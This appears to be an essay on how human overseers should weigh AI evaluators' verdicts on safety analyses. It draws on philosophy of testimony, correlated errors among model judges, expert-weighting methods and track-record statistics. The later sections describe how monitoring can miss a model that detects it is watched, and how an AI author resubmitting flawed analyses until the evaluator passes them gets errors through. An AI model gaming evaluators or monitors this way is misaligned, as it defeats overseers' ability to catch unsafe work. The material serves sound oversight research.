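The overseer and the evaluator read the same document, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the document reports invented test results, both may believe them. She may also read the evaluator's reasons before making up her mind. The table shows what happens when she shares more or fewer of the evaluator's 50 mistakes, if half the analyses are still sound and the evaluator is still right 95% of the time and the overseer 70%.

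| Evaluator's mistakes that she shares | Verdict right when they agree | Verdict right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 100% | 86% |
| 15 of 50 (independent errors) | 98% | 89% |
| 36 of 50 | 95% | 95% |
| 45 of 50 | 94% | 98% |

Following the evaluator is the better bet in every row, but the rows differ in how much her own opinion should affect her confidence. When she shares 36 of the 50 mistakes, her opinion should have almost no effect, so the preemption view is right about her confidence as well as her answer. This could happen if the evaluator had already taken into account everything her opinion was based on, as Constantin and Grundmann assume. When she shares 45, her agreement is slight evidence against the verdict, because nearly all of the evaluator's mistakes are among the verdicts she agrees with, and almost all of her disagreements are her own mistakes.

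She can estimate which row she is in by judging some of the earlier analyses before she sees the evaluator's verdicts or the specialists' answers, and then counting how many of the evaluator's mistakes she also makes. Her estimate would be rough in the track-record variant, because the evaluator made only 16 mistakes there.

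## The view that testimony gives knowledge but not understanding

Suppose the evaluator is as reliable as anyone could ask, and the overseer has good evidence of this and knows that the safety analysis is sound. When the board asks her why it is sound, all she can say is that the evaluator passed it. On the understanding view, testimony alone can't give her a grasp of what makes the analysis sound.

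### Six abilities

The most detailed account of what she lacks comes from the philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*. Hills writes about moral claims, but her account fits the safety analysis with little change. To understand why it is sound, the overseer must be right about what makes it sound, and in suitable circumstances she must be able to:

1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is sound;
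2. explain this in her own words;
3. conclude from the reason that the analysis is sound, or probably sound;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar analysis from a similar reason;
5. give the right reason when she hears only that this analysis is sound;
6. give the right reason when she hears only that the similar one is.

In the bare-verdict and track-record variants, she can't even start to work out why the analysis is sound. The track record gives her a reason to believe that it is sound, but not an explanation of why.

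The reasons variant is harder to assess. She can follow the explanation that the conclusion rests on two tested assumptions and would survive the failure of either one. By the end of the week she could probably explain this to the board in her own words. But suppose the company's next analysis makes what looks like the same argument, except that both assumptions now depend on a single logging server. One fault could make both fail together, so being able to survive the failure of either one is much less reassuring. She will ask about the server if she understood the first explanation, but will pass the new analysis if she only learned that explanation as a formula.

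Hills compares understanding to know-how because people acquire both by practice. It is hard to learn to swim from an explanation, and it may be just as hard to learn to judge safety arguments that way. She therefore distinguishes understanding why something is so from merely knowing why, since a person can know why without being able to handle similar cases. Robert Howell objects that knowing why requires abilities too. Hills answers that the important question is whether a speaker can simply pass something on to a listener, and that abilities are hard to pass on whatever philosophers call them.

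In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, the philosopher Paulina Sliwa objects instead that Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. Such experience seems to matter in safety work too. An engineer who has watched monitoring fail several times may recognise a weak argument without being able to say why it's weak, and it would be odd to say that she understands nothing about it.

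On Hills's account, nobody can understand why something is so if it isn't so, and this should worry the overseer. If the evaluator had passed one of the flawed analyses and given fluent reasons, the overseer could have followed them, repeated them in her own words and felt that she understood why the analysis was sound. She would have been wrong, but she might not have been able to tell.

### Deferring about right and wrong

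Philosophers have debated the understanding view mostly in ethics, where it is most plausible. Dishaw (2024) observes in *The Object of Moral Understanding* that most recent work in ethics takes moral understanding to be understanding why something is so. The debate centres on what Hills calls *pure moral testimony*, a moral claim given without reasons, like a bare verdict. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking about it, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable. The friend says it is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Many people find this odd, though they wouldn't mind if Eleanor took her friend's word on whether animals can suffer.

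Hills explains the oddity by what it takes to act well. Kant described two shopkeepers who give the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and thought that only the first shopkeeper's action had moral worth. Hills adds someone who gives the right change only because someone else told him it was right. He means well, but he is responding to what he heard rather than to what makes the action right, such as the fact that the money belongs to the customer. In her view, his action is right but not morally worthy. Virtuous people respond directly to the reasons that make an action right. They take advice and talk problems through, but they tend not to accept a moral verdict on someone's word alone.

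Julia Markovits disagrees, arguing that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence. If a doctor tells a patient to take a medicine, the doctor's word is itself a good reason to take it, and a patient who acts on it seems to have done the right thing for the right reason. Hills replies that this makes it hard to distinguish the doctor, who responds to facts about the medicine, from the patient, who responds only to the doctor. But people can admire the doctor's expertise without thinking less of what the patient did. Similarly, an overseer who blocks a risky model because a well-tested evaluator flagged the analysis has acted well on her evidence, even if she couldn't have found the flaw herself.

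Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, goes further and denies that moral testimony has any special problem. She points out that people rely on it whenever they take moral advice. In her example, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's parents have offered less than half the cost. They know that Tom's richer parents would happily pay more, but they can't decide whether it would be fair to ask. They also know that their own interests may be influencing them, so they ask a friend whose judgment they trust. Sliwa thinks this is sensible, for the same reasons that a doctor might ask a colleague to read an X-ray. The friend is less biased and may be better at recognising unfairness, which takes practice.

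Sliwa explains the troubling cases in other ways, without faulting testimony itself. Sam sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should save her at the cost of his new suit. The case is disturbing because he needed to ask. Eleanor's question is so controversial that she can't reasonably expect to find a reliable answer. Other people ask for moral advice because they want to avoid responsibility.

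Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, thinks this leaves Sliwa with a dilemma. If the answer to a moral question is obvious, something is wrong with the person who has to ask. If it is controversial, she shouldn't rely on anyone's answer, so it is unclear when she may rely on testimony at all. The wedding example seems to answer this, because whether the couple may ask Tom's parents is neither obvious nor publicly controversial, and most everyday moral questions are probably like that.

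Someone can accept all of Hills's claims about virtue without concluding that deferring is bad. Chappell's *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that understanding has a value that mere knowledge lacks, but denies that people would understand more if they disregarded reliable testimony. This seems right about the overseer. She gains no understanding by ignoring the verdict, and she can believe it and then work out why it is true. Hills herself says people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

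### Fileva's alternative

Fileva is a moderate *pessimist* about moral testimony. Pessimists think there is something wrong with relying on it, but she claims only that people need a special reason to let others do their moral reasoning for them, though they need none to let a friend work out a restaurant tip. She also argues that the usual explanations of this difference fail.

She argues against the appeal to understanding by pointing out that people often trust their own moral intuitions without understanding them. For example, most people judge different versions of the trolley problem differently, and philosophers have struggled to find a difference between the versions that would justify this. If it is acceptable to rely on an intuition that nobody can explain, a lack of understanding can't be what makes deference unacceptable. She argues similarly against other proposals.

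- *Emotion.* Some philosophers think a moral judgment should come with the right feelings. But someone can properly judge that a disaster in a distant country is terrible without being distraught about it.
- *Virtue.* A perfectly wise person would not need to defer. But it doesn't follow that deferring is inappropriate for anyone else, and gut feelings fall short of perfect wisdom too.
- *Autonomy.* A person who defers still chooses whom to trust. If that isn't enough autonomy, neither is following an intuition she can't explain.

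Hills could answer the point about intuitions by noting that the engineer who senses a weak argument can still draw the right conclusion about new cases, even though she can't explain it. So she has some of the abilities that Hills requires for understanding, while someone who has only been told the answer may have none. Fileva's argument shows that people don't demand full understanding, but they may still demand some.

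Fileva's own explanation is that many Western societies treat moral questions as ones that everyone should help to answer, much as everyone should take part in politics. No single person, however wise, can take every perspective into account, so the community is more likely to find the truth if everyone uses their own judgment. Physics is different, because nobody thinks polling the public would improve it. She adds that communities which defer to scripture or to elders may see nothing wrong with moral deference.

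If she is right, the harm from moral deference to AI evaluators could be hard to see in any single case. An overseer who lets an evaluator decide whether a risk is acceptable may lose very little. But if thousands of overseers defer to the same evaluator, they contribute one opinion on that question instead of thousands.

### Testimony that helps the hearer to understand

An evaluator could do more than announce that an answer is right. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Kenneth Boyd argues that only *deferential* testimony, where the hearer takes the speaker's word, fails to give moral understanding, and that a hearer can gain it from *cooperative* testimony. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, draws a related distinction between teaching by *transmission*, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, and teaching by *propagation*, which gives her first-hand knowledge.

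Fileva would say that propagation isn't learning from testimony, because once a hearer understands well enough why a claim is true, she no longer believes it on the speaker's word. She would go on believing it even if the speaker changed his mind. Boyd and Fileva may disagree mainly about what to call testimony, since both accept that a speaker can help someone to understand.

So how the overseer uses the evaluator matters as well as what it tells her. She could ask it for a variation on the monitoring, such as one with a shared server, decide for herself whether the safety argument still works, and only then look at its answer. This would exercise the abilities needed for similar cases, which she can't get by reading a list of reasons. But when the evaluator corrects her and she can't see why, she has to take its word on that step.

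### Knowledge that a hearer may not use

Pessimists often say that testimony "doesn't work" for some subjects. Robert Hopkins, in *How to be a Pessimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, points out that this could mean two things. On an *Unavailability* account, testimony doesn't make knowledge available to the hearer. On an *Unusability* account, it does at least sometimes, but a further norm forbids her to base a belief on the testimony. For example, a friend might tell her that a film is excellent. On the first account, she can't learn from this that the film is excellent. On the second, she may be able to, but she has no right to that opinion until she has seen the film.

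Hopkins thinks Unusability is the better option for a pessimist. Suppose a friend's opinions of films have nearly always been right in the hearer's experience. She can reason, as Hume would, that the friend is probably right about a new film too. If induction ever gives knowledge, it could give her knowledge here. Someone who still thinks she shouldn't adopt the friend's opinion must therefore have some other norm in mind. Hopkins also rejects the idea that people disagree too much about art for anyone's word to be reliable. If disagreement makes other people unreliable, it should make the hearer doubt herself as well, and she would have to give up having opinions about films.

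Hopkins argues that a norm against using available knowledge is coherent, even though the point of belief is to get things right, because it only tells people to hold back from believing, never to believe something for a reason unrelated to its truth. He adds that experts already follow such norms. A philosopher may consider a colleague the better judge of a question in their field and still not adopt the colleague's answer before working through the argument. In a similar example from Fileva, a journal reviewer learns that a second reviewer is better placed to judge the manuscript, but would still be wrong simply to adopt the second reviewer's verdict.

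These people may not have to avoid *believing* what they are told. The first reviewer could privately be sure that the second is right and still owe the editor a report of her own. Hopkins considers a weaker position like this, on which people may believe aesthetic testimony but not assert it as their own view. It explains why it is strange to say "*Doubt* is great" about a film one hasn't seen, but not strange to say "*Doubt* is great, according to a friend". He thinks this position is too weak to count as pessimism. It may be enough for an overseer, since her employer is probably concerned with what she signs.

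### Four kinds of verdict

Hopkins's distinction gives different results depending on what an evaluator is judging, such as whether a sum is right, a drug works, an answer is fair or a poem is good.

The sum is the easiest case, because a calculator can make the knowledge available and no norm forbids an accountant to use it. An exam candidate may not use it, but that is because the examiners want to know whether she can add. Hopkins mentions that some people are pessimists about mathematical testimony. Pessimism is more plausible for theorems than for sums, because a mathematician often wants to know why a theorem is true, and even a machine-checked proof might not show her that.

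People can also know through testimony that a drug works, provided that someone has run good trials. Understanding why it works matters much less here than it may seem. Doctors successfully treated headaches with aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane and his colleagues worked out in 1971 how it acts. A patient may take her doctor's word that a drug works, but a regulator's reviewer may not, because her job is to assess the trials. Any norm against relying on testimony therefore depends on the person's role, not on the subject.

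It is less clear that an evaluator has any knowledge of fairness to give. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. In 52 (75%), researchers scored the models' judgments against a reference answer, which might come from experts or crowdworkers. Only 10 (15%) assessed whether a judgment was reasonable regardless of whether it matched a reference, and only 33 (48%) asked for justifications. Snoswell and colleagues object that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct answer to score against. An evaluator that is "90% accurate about fairness" may therefore just agree with a group of crowdworkers 90% of the time. They also found that almost all the tests used cases in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant details, so a good score doesn't show that a model would notice them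 in a long document.

Some fairness questions do have clear answers. If a company pays one of two equally good workers less because of her surname, that is unfair, and someone could come to know this from an evaluator. Hills, Sliwa and Fileva disagree about whether that person may then rely on the evaluator's word. Sliwa seems right that an overseer who suspects herself of bias should take the verdict seriously. But the overseer should also ask for the reasons, because people who disagree about fairness often disagree about what is relevant. It takes experiments to find out whether people who receive an AI's moral advice actually respond to its reasons.

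The poem is the clearest case of Unusability. An evaluator could have an excellent record of predicting which poems a reader will admire once she has read them, and it would be sensible for her to use the evaluator to choose what to read next. But if she told her friends that a poem was beautiful on the evaluator's word alone, she would mislead them. A prize judge who picked winners on its word alone would not be doing her job, even if every winner deserved to win.

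The safety analysis is mostly like the drug example. Whether monitoring would catch the model is a factual question that tests can help answer. But how much damage counts as "serious" is partly a moral question, so that part of the verdict is more like the one about fairness. The overseer could ask the evaluator to answer the two questions separately.

### Does understanding matter if the verdicts are right?

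The practical case for understanding is that the overseer will need it later. The company may change a monitor after the evaluator has passed the analysis, and someone has to realise that this matters. Howell worries that moral beliefs taken from testimony can be isolated from a person's other beliefs, and the same could happen here. An overseer who believes only that the analysis is sound may not think of it when she hears about the monitor. Hills replies that such beliefs needn't be isolated, and that people can connect them with their other beliefs afterwards. That is true, but the overseer would need to know something about the argument to make the connection.

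Understanding could also help her notice the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose it let her catch a third of the flawed analyses that the evaluator passes, but also led her to wrongly reject 3% of the sound ones. Of the 168 passes in the track record, she would reject 4 of the 12 flawed analyses and about 5 of the 156 sound ones. The share of sound analyses among those she accepted would rise from about 93% to 95%.

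Someone who thinks only correctness matters can answer both points by imagining a better evaluator. The company could have it review the analysis again after every change, so nobody would need to remember what the argument depended on. And if only one in 10,000 of the analyses it passed were wrong, the overseer's understanding would hardly ever help. With the same abilities as before, she would have to review about 30,000 passed analyses to catch one error, and she would wrongly reject about 900 sound ones. An overseer who understood less might do better because she would interfere less.

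This reply is strong when the aim is to get the right answer. If the model can't do serious damage undetected, the company's systems are just as safe whether or not the overseer can explain why. Even with a perfect evaluator, a reader who accepted verdicts about poems without reading them would lose almost everything poetry offers, while an accountant would lose very little by not understanding a sum. Moral verdicts fall somewhere in between. Hills would say that a person who always did the right thing on an evaluator's word still lacked something important, and Fileva would say that the person's community did.

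The reply also assumes that people already know the evaluator is that good. In the track-record variant, they could find this out only because specialists had judged the earlier analyses for themselves. So even if a particular overseer might not need understanding, the specialists do, because if they also deferred to the evaluator, the record would only compare the evaluator's verdicts with those same verdicts.

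## Whether a non-expert can tell which evaluator to trust

Suppose the company has a second AI evaluator review the safety analysis. Evaluator A, the overseer's existing evaluator, reported no serious flaw. Evaluator B reports that the argument fails because nobody tested a model that can detect when the company is monitoring it. The overseer can't believe both reports, and she would have little need for either evaluator if she could settle the question herself.

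Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or none that she trusts enough to judge the experts by. Scientists who assess each other, by contrast, can compare a colleague's claims with their own. Even if the novice might be entitled by default to believe each expert, she can't believe both once she sees that they conflict, so she has to find out more about them. To show how such information can matter, Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed, who hears a man describe the make and colour of each passing car. He has some reason to believe the man until he opens his eyes and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold.

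Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, and each has a counterpart for AI evaluators.

| Evidence about human experts | Counterpart for AI evaluators |
|---|---|
| The arguments they give | Written reasons, which are nearly always fluent |
| Agreement by other experts | Agreement among models |
| Credentials | Benchmark scores |
| Interests and biases | The developer's stake in the verdict |
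| Past performance | Logged verdicts |

### Fluent arguments

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if a novice cannot tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if she can. Most of the important premises in an expert's argument are esoteric, so she can seldom judge the conclusion by checking the argument herself. But she may learn something from how two experts argue with each other. If one rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never manages a reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman puts much less weight on speed and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

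Even the better sign, whether an evaluator answers objections, is of almost no use with AI evaluators. A language model can reply to almost any objection in seconds, and its replies will read well whether or not they are good. The sign is doubtful for human experts too. Grundmann argues in *Experts* that a layperson can see whether someone answers an objection, which even a quack can do, but needs expertise to see whether the answer is correct. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Experiments are needed to find out how far an AI's arguments sway people.

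The exchange can still help the overseer if it turns up exoteric claims, which she can check herself. Suppose evaluator A replies that page 120 describes a test in which the model knew about the monitoring. If page 120 describes no such test, she has caught A in a mistake on the point in dispute, without any expertise. If it does, she still can't tell whether the test was a good one, but she knows that B's objection was wrong as stated. So it is worth asking both evaluators to state their disagreement, as far as possible, in terms of things she can look up.

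### What a second opinion adds

The overseer could also ask more evaluators and count how many agree with A, but Goldman gives two examples of why a count can mislead. A guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so even if a thousand of them agree with him, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. A rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it if all four heard it from the same source.

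He makes the point precise with probabilities. Let H be the claim that an analysis is sound, and suppose that two evaluators, X and Y, both say it is. The strength of this evidence is how much likelier their agreement is if H is true than if it is false:

Pr(X and Y say H | H) / Pr(X and Y say H | not-H) = [Pr(X says H | H) / Pr(X says H | not-H)] × [Pr(Y says H | X says H, and H) / Pr(Y says H | X says H, and not-H)]

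The first bracket is the strength of X's verdict alone, and the second is what Y adds to it. If Y always repeats X, the second bracket equals one and Y adds nothing. Goldman shows that it also equals one if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

Suppose X and Y are each right 90% of the time, and "sound" and "flawed" are equally likely beforehand. X's verdict alone then makes the odds 9 to 1 in its favor.

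| How Y reaches its verdict | Factor that Y adds | Chance that the agreed verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of X | 0.90 / 0.10 = 9 | 99% |
| Repeats X half the time, otherwise independently | 0.95 / 0.55 ≈ 1.7 | 94% |
| Always repeats X | 1 / 1 = 1 | 90% |

Repeating X only half the time already removes more than half of what Y could have contributed.

A minority can outweigh a majority if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. Goldman says he wouldn't expect a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists. Similarly, two dissenting evaluators might count for more than eight versions of a single model.

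A second expert, Y, adds something to the first, X, only if Y had a real chance of catching X's error. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. Y may reach its conclusion independently of X, like a second eyewitness or a separate experiment. Or Y may start from X's reasons but look for objections that X never considered. A second evaluator could rerun the tests itself, or it could look for problems that the first evaluator's report missed.

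### How often models err together

Models can make the same mistakes without copying each other, since they may have learned from much the same data. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, pick the better response in each of 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always err together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

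In the table above, repeating X half the time corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. These three models were slightly worse, at 0.56. With that correlation, if two evaluators are each right 90% of the time, a verdict they agree on is about 93% likely to be right.

Hossain and colleagues also convert the correlation, ρ, into a number of independent judges. A panel of n judges provides about as much information as

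n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which comes to about 1.4 for the three frontier models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families and got about two. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of their accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In this test "right" meant matching the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included items that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings. But the figure was also about two on a set of preference pairs, so that can't be the whole explanation.

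Models that answer a question wrongly often give the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select it.

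The overseer can't judge whether her evaluators are independent by checking that they come from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different developers shared errors about as much as several Gemini models did with one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. If this trend continues, a second evaluator's opinion will become less useful to her as evaluators improve.

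Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier models shared few errors with smaller, openly available ones, and adding five of these to a panel of six frontier models raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker models' mistakes. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

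### Benchmark scores and developers' stakes

Goldman also treats credentials as a kind of agreement. Examiners certify a candidate who uses the methods and accepts the facts that they consider basic, so a degree ultimately shows that other experts agree with her. A benchmark score similarly measures how often a model agrees with whoever wrote the answer key, on the questions they chose. Hossain and colleagues' three frontier judges averaged 92% on the 400 pairs but only 71% on a second set, which concerned the safety of AI responses. The right answers in the second set may be less clear, which would explain some of the drop. Still, an overseer who had seen only the first score would have greatly overestimated how well the judges would do on the second set. A two-hundred-page safety analysis differs from both sets more than they differ from each other.

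Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a review of published studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI evaluator earns nothing from its verdicts, but the company that trained it might. If evaluator A comes from the developer whose model is under review, that is a reason to trust evaluator B more, other things being equal. But B's developer could be a competitor that would gain from a delay. Levy thinks this is typical of lasting disputes, where each side can accuse the other of having a stake and a novice can't tell which side's stake biases it more.

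An evaluator can also have a bias that serves nobody's interests. *Great Models Think Alike* found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Since an AI wrote the safety analysis, the overseer should ask whether A or B is more closely related to that AI. A bias that all evaluators share is harder to find, as Goldman says of biases that affect a whole field. If A and B both tend to be lenient when they apply many rules at once, comparing them won't reveal that leniency.

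### Logged verdicts

Goldman thinks an expert's past performance may be a novice's best evidence. Plato's objection that only an expert can check an expert's claims seems to apply here too, but Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can check it) at one time and exoteric (anyone can check it) later. In 2000, only someone with training could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see. People can also watch a broken air conditioner start working after a repair they could never have suggested. Someone who keeps getting such things right presumably knows something a novice doesn't.

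Grundmann objects that this works for only some subjects. Historians and mathematicians don't make predictions of this kind, and in many other fields laypeople can't understand the results that confirm the predictions. There is also no particular day when people can see whether a safety analysis was sound, so the overseer's record depends on the specialists' answers.

With those answers, however, she can estimate how likely an analysis is to be sound when the evaluators disagree. Evaluator A passed 12 of the 40 flawed analyses and flagged 4 of the 160 sound ones. Suppose B reviewed the same 200 and passed only 4 of the flawed ones but flagged 20 of the sound ones. If their errors are independent, an analysis that A passes and B flags is about 64% likely to be sound, compared with 93% if she knows only that A passed it.

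That figure assumes that A and B make independent errors, which the measurements of shared errors make doubtful. If their errors were independent, A would have passed and B flagged about 30 of the 200 analyses. She can check the figure by finding the analyses in the log that A actually passed and B flagged, and counting how many were sound. This count takes any shared errors into account, and she can do it without knowing anything about monitoring.

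Huang warns in *Track Records* that even complete and accurate records can mislead people who use them too soon. In her simulation, a community of scientists estimates how often a coin lands heads. Each round, every scientist tosses the coin once, updates their beliefs with some error, and then mixes them with the beliefs of whoever has best predicted the tosses so far. The community ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other, because some scientists had good early records by luck and the rest moved towards their beliefs. Once most of them believed nearly the same thing, further tosses could hardly show who was better. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before consulting anyone.

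The model is very simple, but something similar could happen to AI evaluators if developers trained new ones to match whichever had the best early record. The logs would then look more and more alike, so the overseer would learn less from comparing them.

### Whether it takes an expert to use the evidence

Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are good evidence and that people use them. But he denies that they can show a novice that she has been trusting the wrong people, because applying them well takes expertise she lacks.

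Independence is one of his examples. A biologist may properly accept evolutionary theory partly on trust and ignore a line of research because her colleagues have abandoned it. Only someone who knows the field can tell when she is relying on others too much. Past performance raises a similar difficulty. If a car's new brake pads work well, the mechanic can fit brake pads, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. Likewise, if a company rewrites a section because an evaluator flagged a flaw and nothing goes wrong, the overseer still doesn't know whether the flaw was real.

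Philosophers call experts who pass judgment outside their field *epistemic trespassers*, and usually consider their judgments unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides between experts is doing much the same thing and is at least as unreliable. He thinks people actually extend trust they already have, for instance from a university to its graduates or from a journal to its authors. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources will extend that trust just as carefully.

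Grundmann faces a similar circularity, since a layperson who wants to count the experts on each side must already know who the experts are. He proposes trusting science as an institution that selects competent people, unless there are signs that it has stopped working properly. But as Ross pointed out, society has only a short history with opaque AI.

The research on shared errors partly supports Levy. Researchers needed labelled data to measure how much the errors of different companies' models overlap, and an overseer has to take their word for the result. She could easily have assumed that models from three companies would give her three independent opinions.

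But Levy's argument is strongest where the two sides dispute the record itself, as climate sceptics dispute the temperature data. He says that such disputes seldom last when the record is easy to read. The disagreement between A and B may be only a day old, and the company can test both evaluators on the same analyses. The overseer would still be extending her trust from the specialists to whichever evaluator agrees with them more often, but she would learn something that could change her mind about which evaluator to believe. Levy allows that extending trust has some value of this kind, and that may be enough for her purposes.

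### Weighting evaluators by their mistakes

A method from machine learning, *prediction with expert advice*, lets a novice combine advisers' judgments without any knowledge of their subject. Herrmann (2022) applies it to Goldman's problem. Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* explains how the philosopher Gerhard Schurz has used results from the same field to argue that induction itself is justified. In a standard version with N evaluators, the overseer would proceed as follows.

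1. She gives every evaluator a weight of 1.
2. For each new analysis, her confidence that it is sound is the share of the total weight that belongs to evaluators that pass it.
3. When the true answer arrives, each evaluator suffers a *loss* of 0 if it was right and 1 if it was wrong. Her own loss is the distance between her confidence and the truth, so 70% confidence in a sound analysis costs her 0.3.
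4. She multiplies the weight of each evaluator that was wrong by e^(−η), where η is a small number that she chose at the start.

After T verdicts, her total loss exceeds that of the best evaluator by at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8.

This holds because the total weight shrinks whenever evaluators mislead her, but it can never fall below the weight of the best evaluator, which shrinks only when that evaluator errs. If the best one has made few mistakes, she can't have lost much more. The first term is the cost of not knowing at the start which evaluator is best, and the second is the cost of reacting to each answer. Choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes their sum as small as possible, which gives

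√((T/2) ln N).

For 10 evaluators and 1,000 verdicts, this limit is about 34. The best value of η is then about 0.14, so each mistake reduces an evaluator's weight by about 13%. If the best evaluator makes 50 mistakes, the overseer's total loss is at most about 84. Her excess loss is at most 3.4 per hundred verdicts. Over 10,000 verdicts, that limit falls to about 1.1 per hundred, so her average loss approaches that of the best evaluator as verdicts accumulate. Over only 200 verdicts, it is 7.6 per hundred, which is not very reassuring.

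The guarantee doesn't require the evaluators to err independently, or even to perform in future as they did in the past. But it ensures only that she will do nearly as well as the best of them, so if all ten miss the same flaws, she will too. Kohli found that established ways of weighting judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Matching the best judge would still have been worthwhile there. The majority did not do noticeably better than the best judge on any of Kohli's three main datasets, and on one of them the majority was right only 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best judge.

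The overseer also has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. If every mistake counts the same, A is better than B, with 16 mistakes to 24. If missing a flaw is three times as bad as a false alarm, A's total is 40 and B's is 32, so B should get more weight. She can't make that choice from the evaluators' records alone, because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

Above all, the method needs the true answer after each verdict. A weather forecast can be checked the next day, but the overseer gets a true answer only when specialists examine an analysis. Without these answers she can't calculate the evaluators' losses, and the guarantee doesn't apply. Substituting the evaluators' majority verdict for a missing answer would reward evaluators for sharing the common mistakes. If B alone noticed a real flaw, B would lose weight because the other nine had missed it.

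## What a track record shows when nobody can check the answer

Overseers will often want an AI evaluator's verdict on work whose answer nobody can check. The evaluator's track record will then come only from work that somebody could check. How far that record supports the new verdict depends on how the two kinds of work differ.

### What a clean record proves

In the best case, specialists pick n of the evaluator's passes at random, examine each one thoroughly and find no mistakes. If a share p of all its passes were wrong, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So the overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of the passes are wrong.

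| Passes checked, none wrong | Error rate she can rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | above 10% |
| 200 | above 1.5% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | above 0.01% |

The 95% means that if more than 3/n of the passes were wrong, specialists would get a clean result less than one time in twenty. The chance that no more than 3/n of this evaluator's passes are wrong also depends on how good she had reason to think it was beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

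One mistake raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The overseer's own evaluator was wrong in 12 of 168 passes, or about 7%, so its true error rate could be as high as 11%.

The rule also assumes that the checks are independent. If the 200 clean passes came from ten documents, each in twenty near-identical versions that the evaluator was bound to treat alike, she would have only ten independent checks, and her limit would be about 26%.

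### When the questions change

The limit holds only for questions like those the specialists checked. The table shows what happens to 1,000 analyses as the work changes, given an evaluator that catches 95% of flawed analyses and passes 95% of sound ones.

| Flawed work | Share of it caught | Passes | Wrong passes | Chance that a pass is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 932 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 30% | 95% | 680 | 15 | 2.2% |
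| 30%, made to look sound | 50% | 815 | 150 | 18% |

If specialists checked 200 passes while only 2% of the work was flawed, they would find no mistakes about four times in five. The overseer would then correctly conclude that fewer than 1.5% of passes were wrong. If the work later changed as in the last row, the true rate would be twelve times the limit she was still relying on.

The number of analyses that the evaluator flags rises from 68 to 185 in every thousand, which might alert her to the change. But if she assumes that the evaluator still catches 95% of flawed work, she will infer that about 15% of the analyses are flawed and that a pass is wrong about 0.9% of the time. The missed flaws don't appear in her figures, so she can discover them only if somebody examines analyses that the evaluator passed.

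Flawed work can come to look sound without anyone intending it. If an AI author revises and resubmits each analysis until the evaluator passes it, every attempt gives a flawed analysis another chance to pass. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, just over half of the flawed analyses would pass within 14 attempts. Almost all the sound ones would pass too, so with 30% of the work flawed, about 18% of the final passes would be wrong, even though the evaluator would be no worse at reviewing a single document.

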